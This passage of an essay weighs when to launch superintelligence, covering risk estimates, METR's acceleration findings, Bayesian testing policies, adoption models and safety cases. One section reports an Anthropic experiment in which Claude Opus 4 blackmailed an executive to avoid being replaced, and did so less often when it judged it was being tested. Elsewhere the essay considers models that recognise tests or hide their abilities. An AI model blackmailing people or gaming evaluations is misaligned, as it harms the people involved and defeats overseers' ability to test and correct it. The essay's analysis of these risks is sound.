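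Critics of decomposition say it makes risks look too small. People tend to give each step a moderate probability without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened, and six moderate probabilities multiply to a low one. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. But decomposition shows where two people disagree, and it connects the risk to the choice of path. If extra time for research cut the probability of the third step from 40 to 20 percent, the total risk would halve. Someone who doubts that slowing down would help can then name the step it wouldn't change.

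Scenario analysis describes a few possible futures in detail instead of estimating their probability. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a race to superintelligence month by month and has two endings. Developers press on in one and the AI kills everyone, while in the other they slow down and humans keep control. A scenario can show decisions and warning signs that a single percentage leaves out. It can also mislead, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. The AI Futures Project described a plausible path from slowing down to safety, but that does not show that slowing down usually leads to safety.

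### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone might produce a strong technical argument that a certain system is extremely safe. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why a very low estimate of this kind is only as good as the argument behind it. They had in mind physicists' assurances that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

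P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose that a safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, that there is a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would be 5 percent if it were flawed. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 2,000. That is 500 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the argument until it gave one in a billion would make practically no difference. It would help much more to have other people look for flaws, or to find a separate argument that does not depend on the same assumptions.

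Capable people sometimes miss serious flaws. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, expected an explosion of about six megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

For superintelligence, this limits how safe anyone can claim a launch to be. In the earlier worked example, a person trying to maximize humanity's survival launched at a risk of 0.45 percent. Suppose the risk would be 20 percent if the safety argument were flawed. Even if the risk would otherwise be zero, the argument could have at most a 2.25 percent chance of being flawed for the overall risk to stay within 0.45 percent. Few people would be that confident in a new argument about a new kind of system.

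The weak point in the estimate is the risk that remains if the safety argument fails. A system may still be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed, so someone has to judge how dangerous it would be in that case. A critic can make anything look reckless by choosing a high enough number. For the particle accelerator, there were independent reasons to think the number was tiny, such as the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

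The same correction applies to very high estimates. An argument might imply a 99.9 percent chance of extinction but have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the risk is 10 percent when the argument is wrong, the total risk is about 82 percent. That would still exceed most of the thresholds discussed earlier, but the chance of survival would be about 18 percent, 180 times what the argument alone implies.

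### Measuring the pace of development

The pace of AI progress is easier to study than its risk, because developers test their models constantly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

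The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

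The estimated doubling depends on how the data are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different treatments of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. The people on the project disagreed, but most came to accept the estimate of about two.

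Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, though secrecy also serves the company's commercial interest. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

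The result surprised some well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks that a doubling implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides progress into growth in training compute and improvement in methods. If each had supplied half of past progress, for example, and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. She allows for methods having to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods require both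 researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so labor would have to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate of the required productivity increase to ten times.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain, about 12 times, in informal Slack polls. METR has reason to treat those answers as very weak evidence. In an experiment in early 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 percent slower, although the programmers thought they had become faster. A newer experiment with better tools probably understates AI's effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers now refuse to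 take part because they would have to do some of the work without AI. The people AI helps most are probably among them.

According to Cotra, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if each gain in capability speeds up the research behind the next one. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. One company's record over one year is also limited evidence to extrapolate from.

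Figures from OpenAI also suggest that progress is speeding up, but by less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026, though staff may have given the agents different tasks as they improved. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on the company's internal version of the capabilities index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. That is about 17 percent faster, far from a doubling,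 although the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not be comparable.

### The missing measure of safety progress

None of these figures is an estimate of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both judgments are about systems that existed then, and they do not settle how dangerous much stronger successors would be.

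Safety research has no equivalent of the capabilities index. OpenAI reports that the working time it documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, but this measures effort, which might have produced a great deal of protection or hardly any. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, Claude agents improved a score on one problem. To express such results as a reduction in risk, we would need to know the hazard before and after the work, and nobody has observed either. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but a lower count may mean that the model has become safer or that it has learned to recognize the tests.

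Suppose that developers would have reached some dangerous capability in two years at the old pace, and that deploying it with today's safety methods would carry a 50 percent risk. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 20 percent a year, they would arrive with a risk of 32 percent. If AI doubles the speed of capability research, they arrive after one year. The risk is then 40 percent if safety research continues at its old pace, 32 percent if it also doubles in speed, and 26 percent if it triples. METR's estimate of the pace of capability progress is compatible with all three cases.

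## Letting evidence decide when to proceed

Because the risk and the rate of safety progress are both so uncertain, any launch date chosen in advance will probably be too early or too late. Developers can do better with a *policy*, a rule for what they will do in response to each result they might see.

In the earlier worked example, the best wait for people now alive is 3.2 years if a launch today carries a 20 percent risk and 9.4 years if it carries an 80 percent risk. Someone who thinks the two risks are equally likely and must commit to one date should wait 7.3 years, which is about four years too long in the first case and two years too short in the second. Learning the true risk first would raise average remaining life from 1,059 to about 1,088 years. The gain is modest because launching is worthwhile in both cases, so the evidence changes only the date. Evidence is worth much more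 when it could show that nobody should launch at all.

### The value of waiting for information

Economists worked out this idea in the 1970s while studying the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and the development can't be undone. If people may learn more later, preserving the area has an extra *option value* because it leaves both choices open. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they aren't risk-averse.

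A launch of superintelligence has the same structure. Suppose that a successful launch is worth 100, life without superintelligence is worth 60 and extinction is worth 0. The system is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 5 percent risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 65 percent risk. The average risk is 35 percent, so launching today is worth 65, which is better than never launching. But suppose a year of testing would reveal which kind of system it is, and the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 3. Developers would launch the safe system, for a value of 95, and abandon the dangerous one, for a value of 60. The average is 77.5, or 74.5 after subtracting 3 for the delay, so waiting is worth 9.5 more than launching today.

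This advantage disappears if the developers learn nothing from the year of testing, because they would then launch a year later with the same 35 percent risk, which is worth only 62. It also disappears if they launch whatever the tests show. If the tests identify the system correctly less than 58 percent of the time, the average risk is under 40 percent even after a bad result. Launching is still better than giving up at that level of risk, so the result should not change anyone's decision. The tests must be right at least 68 percent of the time to be worth the year's delay.

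Waiting helps only if it keeps the choice open. A person who dies during the delay cannot benefit from a later launch, and a rival might launch first. The argument for waiting also does not always favor caution when people choose how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The basic argument therefore applies more clearly to a launch, which is close to all or nothing, than to the speed of development.

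### A policy based on tests

Bostrom adds testing to his multiphase model. When a deployable system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent. At the rates he assumes, the first three tests come after roughly 2, 7 and 18 months.

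A test fails with a probability equal to the system's risk at that moment. If a system has risk *r*, it passes with probability 1 − *r*. After a pass, the probability of each risk level changes according to Bayes' rule:

new probability = old probability × (1 − r) / Z,

where *Z* is the overall chance of a pass. After a failure, *r* replaces 1 − *r* and *Z* is the overall chance of a failure.

The table shows how passing several tests in a row changes the probabilities. It is a new calculation based on Bostrom's seven levels, not one of his results, and it leaves out any safety work done between tests.

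| Risk level | Before testing | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 28% | 35% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 27% | 32% | 35% |
| 20% | 14% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| 50% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| 80% or more | 43% | 7% | 2% | 0.3% |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **12%** | **9%** |

Before the first test, the overall chance of a pass is one half. A system with a 1 percent risk passes 99 percent of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the risk is 1 percent from 1/7 to (1/7 × 0.99)/0.5, or 28 percent. A failure on the first test would raise the average risk from 50 to 80 percent. One pass and one failure would leave it at 50 percent. Including the safety work changes the average risk after three passes only slightly, to 8.5 percent.

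Three passes practically rule out the worst systems, but they leave a 26 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent or higher. As Bostrom points out, such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the worked example, a person who counted only existing people launched at a risk of 9.8 percent, and three passes would satisfy them. Someone maximizing humanity's survival launched at 0.45 percent. Tests alone could never satisfy that person, because the lowest risk in the model is 1 percent. Even ten passes in a row would leave an average risk of 3.8 percent.

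To find the best policy, Bostrom works backwards from a distant final date in steps of 0.05 years, or about 18 days. At each date *t*, and for each set of beliefs *b* about the risk, he compares the value of launching, *U*, with the value of waiting one more step and then following the best policy:

W(t, b) = max{ U(t, b), E[W(t + 0.05, b′)] },

where *W* is the value of following the best policy, *E* is an average over possible results and *b′* is what the developers will believe after any new test. The resulting policy launches early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In most of his scenarios the expected delay is short but greater than zero, and if the initial risk is not high, the policy usually launches within a year or two. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes shortens the wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The overall improvement is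 small, partly because the tests are rare and not very sensitive. Real tests could also help by showing researchers which faults to fix, which the model leaves out.

### When passing a test means little

The update treats each pass as independent evidence, but three tests by the same team may all miss the same danger. If there is a 10 percent chance that the tests cannot detect the danger at all, so that every system passes them, the average risk after three passes is 19 percent instead of 9. It falls only to about 18 percent after five or six passes, then rises to 21 percent after 20, because a long run of passes is evidence that the tests do not work. A different kind of test, designed by people who make different assumptions, would be more informative than another repetition.

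A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, describes an experiment that put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, researchers told the model to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being evaluated. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else may explain part of the gap. But a company that looked only at the second group would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the first by a factor of about eight.

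In Bostrom's model, this kind of behavior could make a clean test record a sign of slightly higher risk. If every system with a risk of 80 percent or more recognized the tests and passed them, the average risk among systems that passed three tests would be 54 percent, up from 50 percent before testing, because safer systems would sometimes fail and the most dangerous ones never would.

Bostrom assumes that the failure rate of a test equals the risk of a launch. That would not hold even for a model that behaves the same everywhere, because nobody can run trial launches that might end in extinction and count the failures. Researchers have to measure something else, such as how often a model deceives its users in a simulated office, and judge how that relates to what it would do with real power. The numbers in the table therefore show how useful testing would be in the best case.

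### Gradual adoption

Society could also learn about a technology by introducing it gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the harm they suffer grows with the technology's capabilities.

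As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more confident that nothing will. Let μ (mu) be the probability that a disaster will ever happen and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to. While no disaster occurs, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ).

In their example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster, if there is one, comes after 20 years on average. μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

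A sector should switch once its gain in output exceeds

μ · λ · η · L,

where η (eta) is the chance that it could not switch back and *L* is the discounted loss it would then suffer. The sectors where harm would be smallest should switch first. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up as people become fairly sure that no disaster is coming. With half the sectors unable to switch back and harm of one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year. It takes almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

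Faster growth in a new technology justifies slower adoption if the harm it could do exceeds the sector's output, and faster adoption if the harm is smaller. One reason for going slower is that the technology's capacity for harm grows faster too. Suppose the harm would be three times the sector's output, the old and new technologies start out equally good, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Applying Acemoglu and Lensman's condition to their own figures, the loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster is 193 years of current output if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and 1,050 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. The other reason is that delay matters less when growth is faster, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

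Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the harm its users ignore. If regulators cannot do that, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record.

These results are a better guide to the spread of ordinary AI than to the launch of superintelligence. In the model, growth must stay below the discount rate, which rules out the explosive growth many people expect from superintelligence. The model also treats sectors that have not adopted the technology as safe from its harm. This is reasonable for a school that avoids a harmful teaching program, but refusing to use a superintelligence would not protect a hospital if the system took over the world.

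### Learning that requires deployment

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology becomes widespread. Joshua Gans objects that some harms appear only in use. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) shows that this can reverse the advice to go slowly.

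His model has two periods. In each one, using AI brings a benefit *b* per unit of adoption, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. At the start, the probability that AI is harmful is μ. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals *x*, the share of possible uses that people adopt. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls to

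μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

Adopting AI everywhere settles the question after one period, while adopting it nowhere teaches people nothing. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below *b*/*d*. If people can learn from use and reverse their decision, the limit rises to

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ (delta) is the weight they give to the second period. (The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own calculation of expected value gives a plus.)

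The table shows how much to adopt in the first period, according to the model, when the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. In the last column, laboratory tests detect harm 80 percent of the time without requiring any adoption.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
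|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Everything | Everything | 78% | Nothing yet |
| 35% | Nothing | Everything | 46% | Nothing yet |
| 45% | Nothing | Everything | Nothing | Nothing yet |

If people can reverse adoption, even someone who thinks AI is probably not worth using should try it, because the expected gain in the second period makes up for the expected loss in the first. If they can't, learning from use makes optimists more careful and moderate pessimists more willing to experiment. If laboratory research can provide this information, both should wait for it.

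Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when their conditions closely match those outside, as with drugs and building materials, and less well when the effects depend on how people react. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behavior only after millions have used it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends running small experiments while people can still limit any damage, instead of pausing.

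That advice is sensible for the harms he has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. It does not apply to a catastrophe that ends human control, because nobody could use what the first period revealed. Developers can still learn from the use of weaker systems, provided that people can recover from any disaster those systems cause and that the systems' behavior is a good guide to how the next generation will behave. The second condition becomes harder to meet as the gap between generations grows.

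Other economists combine the two kinds of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between releasing an AI system immediately and restricting it to a trial, then use the trial's results to release or withdraw it. They show that taxes alone cannot achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) derives a speed limit that adapts as a company learns both by using a technology and by waiting.

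Some parts of a plan can be fixed before the evidence comes in, though. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who must set how a company divides its computing power before knowing how well safety research works. For the technologies he tests, fixing the shares in advance does little harm unless safety work also advances capability. A company could therefore commit to a safety budget today and still use later results to decide whether to launch.

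### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms already write safety cases. Britain made them compulsory for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why the system is safe, and a regulator can refuse permission if the explanation is inadequate. An AI developer would likewise have to show that its system is safe enough before launching it, and a lack of proof that the system is dangerous would not be sufficient.

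A safety case for a superintelligent system would need to describe the system, who will use it and for what, and how much risk is acceptable. It would also need to list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe and give evidence against each one. Developers could try to show that the system lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it even if it tried, or that it would not try. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it fails by definition for a system that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. Safeguards become harder to rely on when the system is more capable than the people who designed them. A case for launching superintelligence would therefore depend heavily on evidence about the system's goals, and behavioral tests are weakest at providing that kind of evidence.

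A safety case has to include evidence of how often its tests would detect harm, as well as the test results. By Gans's formula for laboratory learning, if the chance that a system is harmful starts at 30 percent and tests would detect harm 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 4 percent. If the tests would detect harm only 10 percent of the time, a clean result lowers it only to 28 percent. Developers can get some evidence about detection rates by training models to have hidden dangerous behavior and asking testers to find it without telling them what to look for. If the testers find 18 out of 20 planted faults, their detection rate for such faults is about 90 percent, but it could be much lower for faults that arise naturally in a more capable system.

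A record without failures shows that a risk is small only if the record is long. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk of catastrophe is below 0.45 percent would therefore take roughly 670 launches without one. Developers cannot collect that record, so they must argue from an understanding of how the system works, and that argument could be wrong.

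Writing a safety case does not guarantee that anyone takes it seriously. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the crash. The people who prepared it had already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Independent reviewers with access to the evidence and the power to refuse a launch could reduce this danger. They would need to state in advance what evidence would satisfy them. Otherwise, a developer could keep revising its argument until they gave in, or they could refuse indefinitely.

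## Choosing when probabilities cannot be agreed

People whose initial estimates differ widely can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one official thinks a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and another thinks the chance is 90 percent. Both then see a test result that is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the first official's estimate falls to about 3 percent, but the second's falls only to about 69 percent. If they have to act together before more evidence arrives, they need a way to choose that does not require them to agree on a probability.

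### Four rules applied to one example

Bostrom's formula for the average remaining life of people now alive gives a simple way to compare launch dates. Suppose that the risk from launching today is either 5 or 50 percent, that safety research lowers it by 20 percent a year, and that people can launch now, in three years or in ten. The table shows how many more years people now alive can expect to live in each case. These figures are new calculations and do not appear in Bostrom's work. *Regret* is how many fewer years a plan gives than the best plan for the same starting risk, calculated before rounding.

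| Delay | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 50% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,330 | 700 | 700 | 341 |
| 3 years | 1,268 | 969 | 969 | 71 |
| 10 years | 1,093 | 1,041 | 1,041 | 237 |

*Expected value* is the average result, weighted by probability. If *q* is the probability that the risk starts at 50 percent, the three plans are worth

1,330 − 630q, 1,268 − 299q and 1,093 − 53q.

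Launching now is best if *q* is below about 0.19, waiting three years is best up to about 0.71, and waiting ten years is best above that. People can use this rule without agreeing on the exact probability. An official who puts *q* at 0.25 and one who puts it at 0.65 should both wait three years.

*Maximin* means choosing the plan whose worst possible result is least bad, which here is the ten-year delay. Since a higher starting risk makes every plan worse, someone following maximin acts as if the risk were certain to be 50 percent, the highest value considered. If the delay could be any length, they would wait 7.3 years, as in the earlier worked example.

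Maximin is very sensitive to which futures people put on the list. Suppose they add one in which the risk is 95 percent and research never lowers it. The worst results become 70, 68 and 63 years, so the rule favors launching at once. If they also add a future in which any launch kills everyone, maximin favors never launching, which gives people 40 years in every case. People who use maximin to avoid arguing about probabilities may therefore still argue about which extreme futures are plausible enough to include.

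*Minimax regret* means choosing the plan whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best plan, is smallest. The largest regret is 71 years for the three-year delay, 341 years for launching now, and 237 years for waiting ten years. If any length of delay were allowed, the minimax-regret choice would be about 3.4 years.

Extreme futures influence this rule less, sometimes too little. In a future where every launch kills everyone, a person who launches loses at most the 40 years they would otherwise have had. That is less than 71, so adding this future does not change the choice. Many people would consider this a serious flaw. It arises because the calculation counts only the remaining years of people now alive, and it would disappear if the calculation also gave great weight to the survival of later generations.

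Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a crash program of safety research that would give people 1,250 years if the risk is high but only 900 if it is low. Its largest regret is 430, so nobody following the rule would adopt it. But it raises the largest regret of the three-year delay to 281, so the ten-year delay becomes the best choice.

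*Satisficing* means deciding what result is good enough and choosing the plan that achieves it in the most futures. If people want at least 1,000 years, only the ten-year delay succeeds in both futures. If they want to come within 10 percent of the best available result, only the three-year delay does. Satisficing suits groups that can agree on what is acceptable but not on what is likely, though agreeing on what is acceptable may be just as hard.

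### Robust decision making

A person can check every combination of two futures and three plans by hand, but real decisions involve many more. Lempert and Popper trace a method for handling these larger sets to the RAND Corporation in the early 1990s, when they were working on climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies. A colleague, the computer scientist Steve Bankes, was studying how officials could use imperfect computer models to plan for future wars.

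*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes *robust decision making*, a method that reverses the usual practice of predicting the future and then recommending the best plan for it. The people involved first agree on their goals and list the plans they are considering. Analysts then test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions that separate success from failure. The group revises the plan for those conditions, often by adding signs to watch for and actions to take if they appear, and the analysts test it again. The aim is a *robust* plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in some of them.

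A water agency in Southern California used this method after writing a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. The plan failed in 120 of 200 simulated futures, meaning it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency had expected. Failure depended on three things happening together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, less of it reached the underground reserves, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. The analysts then changed the plan so that managers would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large, which reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage early on, which failed in 25 futures. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported it.

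The method can also expose an assumption that determines the answer. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts tried every level of compensation from zero to 100 percent and found that the guarantee saved money at almost all of them. Plans to build superintelligence quickly and then pause depend on a similar assumption, that the people in charge will pause when the time comes.

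### A small test of the launch date

The launch example illustrates the whole procedure. Here the risk starts at 5, 20, 50 or 80 percent and falls by 5, 20 or 50 percent a year, which gives 12 possible futures. Each cell in the table lists which of the three delays, in years, come within 10 percent of the best one. The table is also a new calculation using Bostrom's formula.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
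|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| 20% | 0, 3 | 0, 3, 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 0, 3, 10 | 3, 10 | 3, 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 3, 10 |

The three-year delay succeeds in ten futures, the ten-year delay in seven and an immediate launch in six. The three-year delay fails only in the two futures where the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 20 percent a year or less, because the risk is still 41 percent or more after three years.

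People could instead plan to launch after three years, but wait until the tenth year if the risk is still above 30 percent. This revised plan succeeds in all 12 futures. It requires only a rough estimate of the risk in the third year, because people would have to distinguish a risk of 26 percent from one of 41 percent. That is easier than showing that the risk has fallen to exactly 9.8 percent, but tests that a dangerous model can recognize and pass might not distinguish even 26 percent from 41 percent.

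Counting successes implicitly assigns probabilities, because it gives every future on the list the same weight. If the analyst adds three futures with a starting risk of 95 percent, the ten-year delay succeeds in ten of 15 and the three-year delay in 11, so the two delays do almost equally well. The revised plan still succeeds in all 15. An argument for a plan is more convincing when it would still hold for a different choice of futures, and people who disagree should be allowed to add their own.

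### The five paths under stress

No computer model covers all five paths to superintelligence, but we can still ask where each path fails and how to repair it. The table gives rough answers.

| Path | Futures in which it fails | Possible revision and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Full speed** | The risk is high, and a few years of research would have reduced it a great deal | Prepare a pause in advance; begin it if models start hiding their abilities from testers |
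| **Paced development** | Existing systems are already dangerous, or nobody uses the extra time for safety | Allow each advance only after safety results; restrict existing models if serious incidents become more common |
| **Fast development, then a pause** | The finished system does not speed up safety research, or its owners release it early | Let outsiders block the release; pause sooner if safety work on weaker models stalls |
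| **Moratorium until a condition holds** | The condition is too vague to check, or military projects are exempt | Define the evidence in advance and include military projects; review the condition on fixed dates |
| **Indefinite ban** | Safe superintelligence is possible, and other dangers to humanity are growing | Schedule reviews; allow research to resume if its safety case becomes strong |

Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to backfire, some of which would also damage later decisions. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another one when they need it. If campaigners demand a pause, fail to get it and no disaster follows, the public may stop listening to them. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armed forces, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. Bostrom also expects a ban that grows out of mass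 political opposition to AI to be harder to lift than one that officials adopt for practical reasons.

Once revised, most of the paths become much the same plan, which is to advance in limited steps and tighten or loosen the limits as evidence arrives. Unconditional full speed and an unconditional ban are the hardest to defend without confidence about the risk, because each does very badly in some plausible futures and leaves no way to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the risk is high, so they give little weight to futures in which a ban wastes an opportunity.

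However, the revisions all assume that someone will notice the trigger and act on it. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a system has reasons to interpret ambiguous evidence favorably, and a regulator who has enforced a ban for ten years may have reasons to find further dangers. Even with good triggers, a revised plan may be no more robust than the original if nobody is accountable for them.

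### Preparing for an early arrival

Some measures are worth taking on almost any path. Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument for preparing as if transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society on a vast scale) might arrive soon. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, dangerous systems could go into use without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid early for technical staff, ways to test models and systems for tracking progress, but these would be useful anyway.

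This argument is stronger when preparation costs little relative to the loss it would prevent. If preparation costs *c* and would prevent a loss of *L* from an early arrival, it is worthwhile when the chance of an early arrival exceeds *c*/*L*. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the chance must exceed 2 percent. With a cost of 20, it must exceed 40 percent, and people who disagree about dates may again disagree about whether to prepare.

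Sarma and colleagues also give the case against putting too much weight on early arrival. Money spent on speculative scenarios cannot go to present problems. Premature rules can burden small companies more than large ones, obstruct open-source work, and block defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to an extreme, the argument from asymmetry would justify almost any expense, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

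Sarma and colleagues propose looking for measures that would help on any timetable, such as expertise inside government and forums for international coordination, and timing the rest according to the relevant evidence. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if no company is selling it yet. Changes to job training and unemployment insurance can wait for signs of disruption in the labor market, but governments need to build the capacity for them years ahead. They acknowledge that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of these preparations would not be ready in time.

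This advice is good for preparation but less useful for deciding when to launch. Hiring more model testers costs little if the danger proves small, but delaying superintelligence by ten years could result in a great many deaths, at least if Bostrom is right about the medical benefits.

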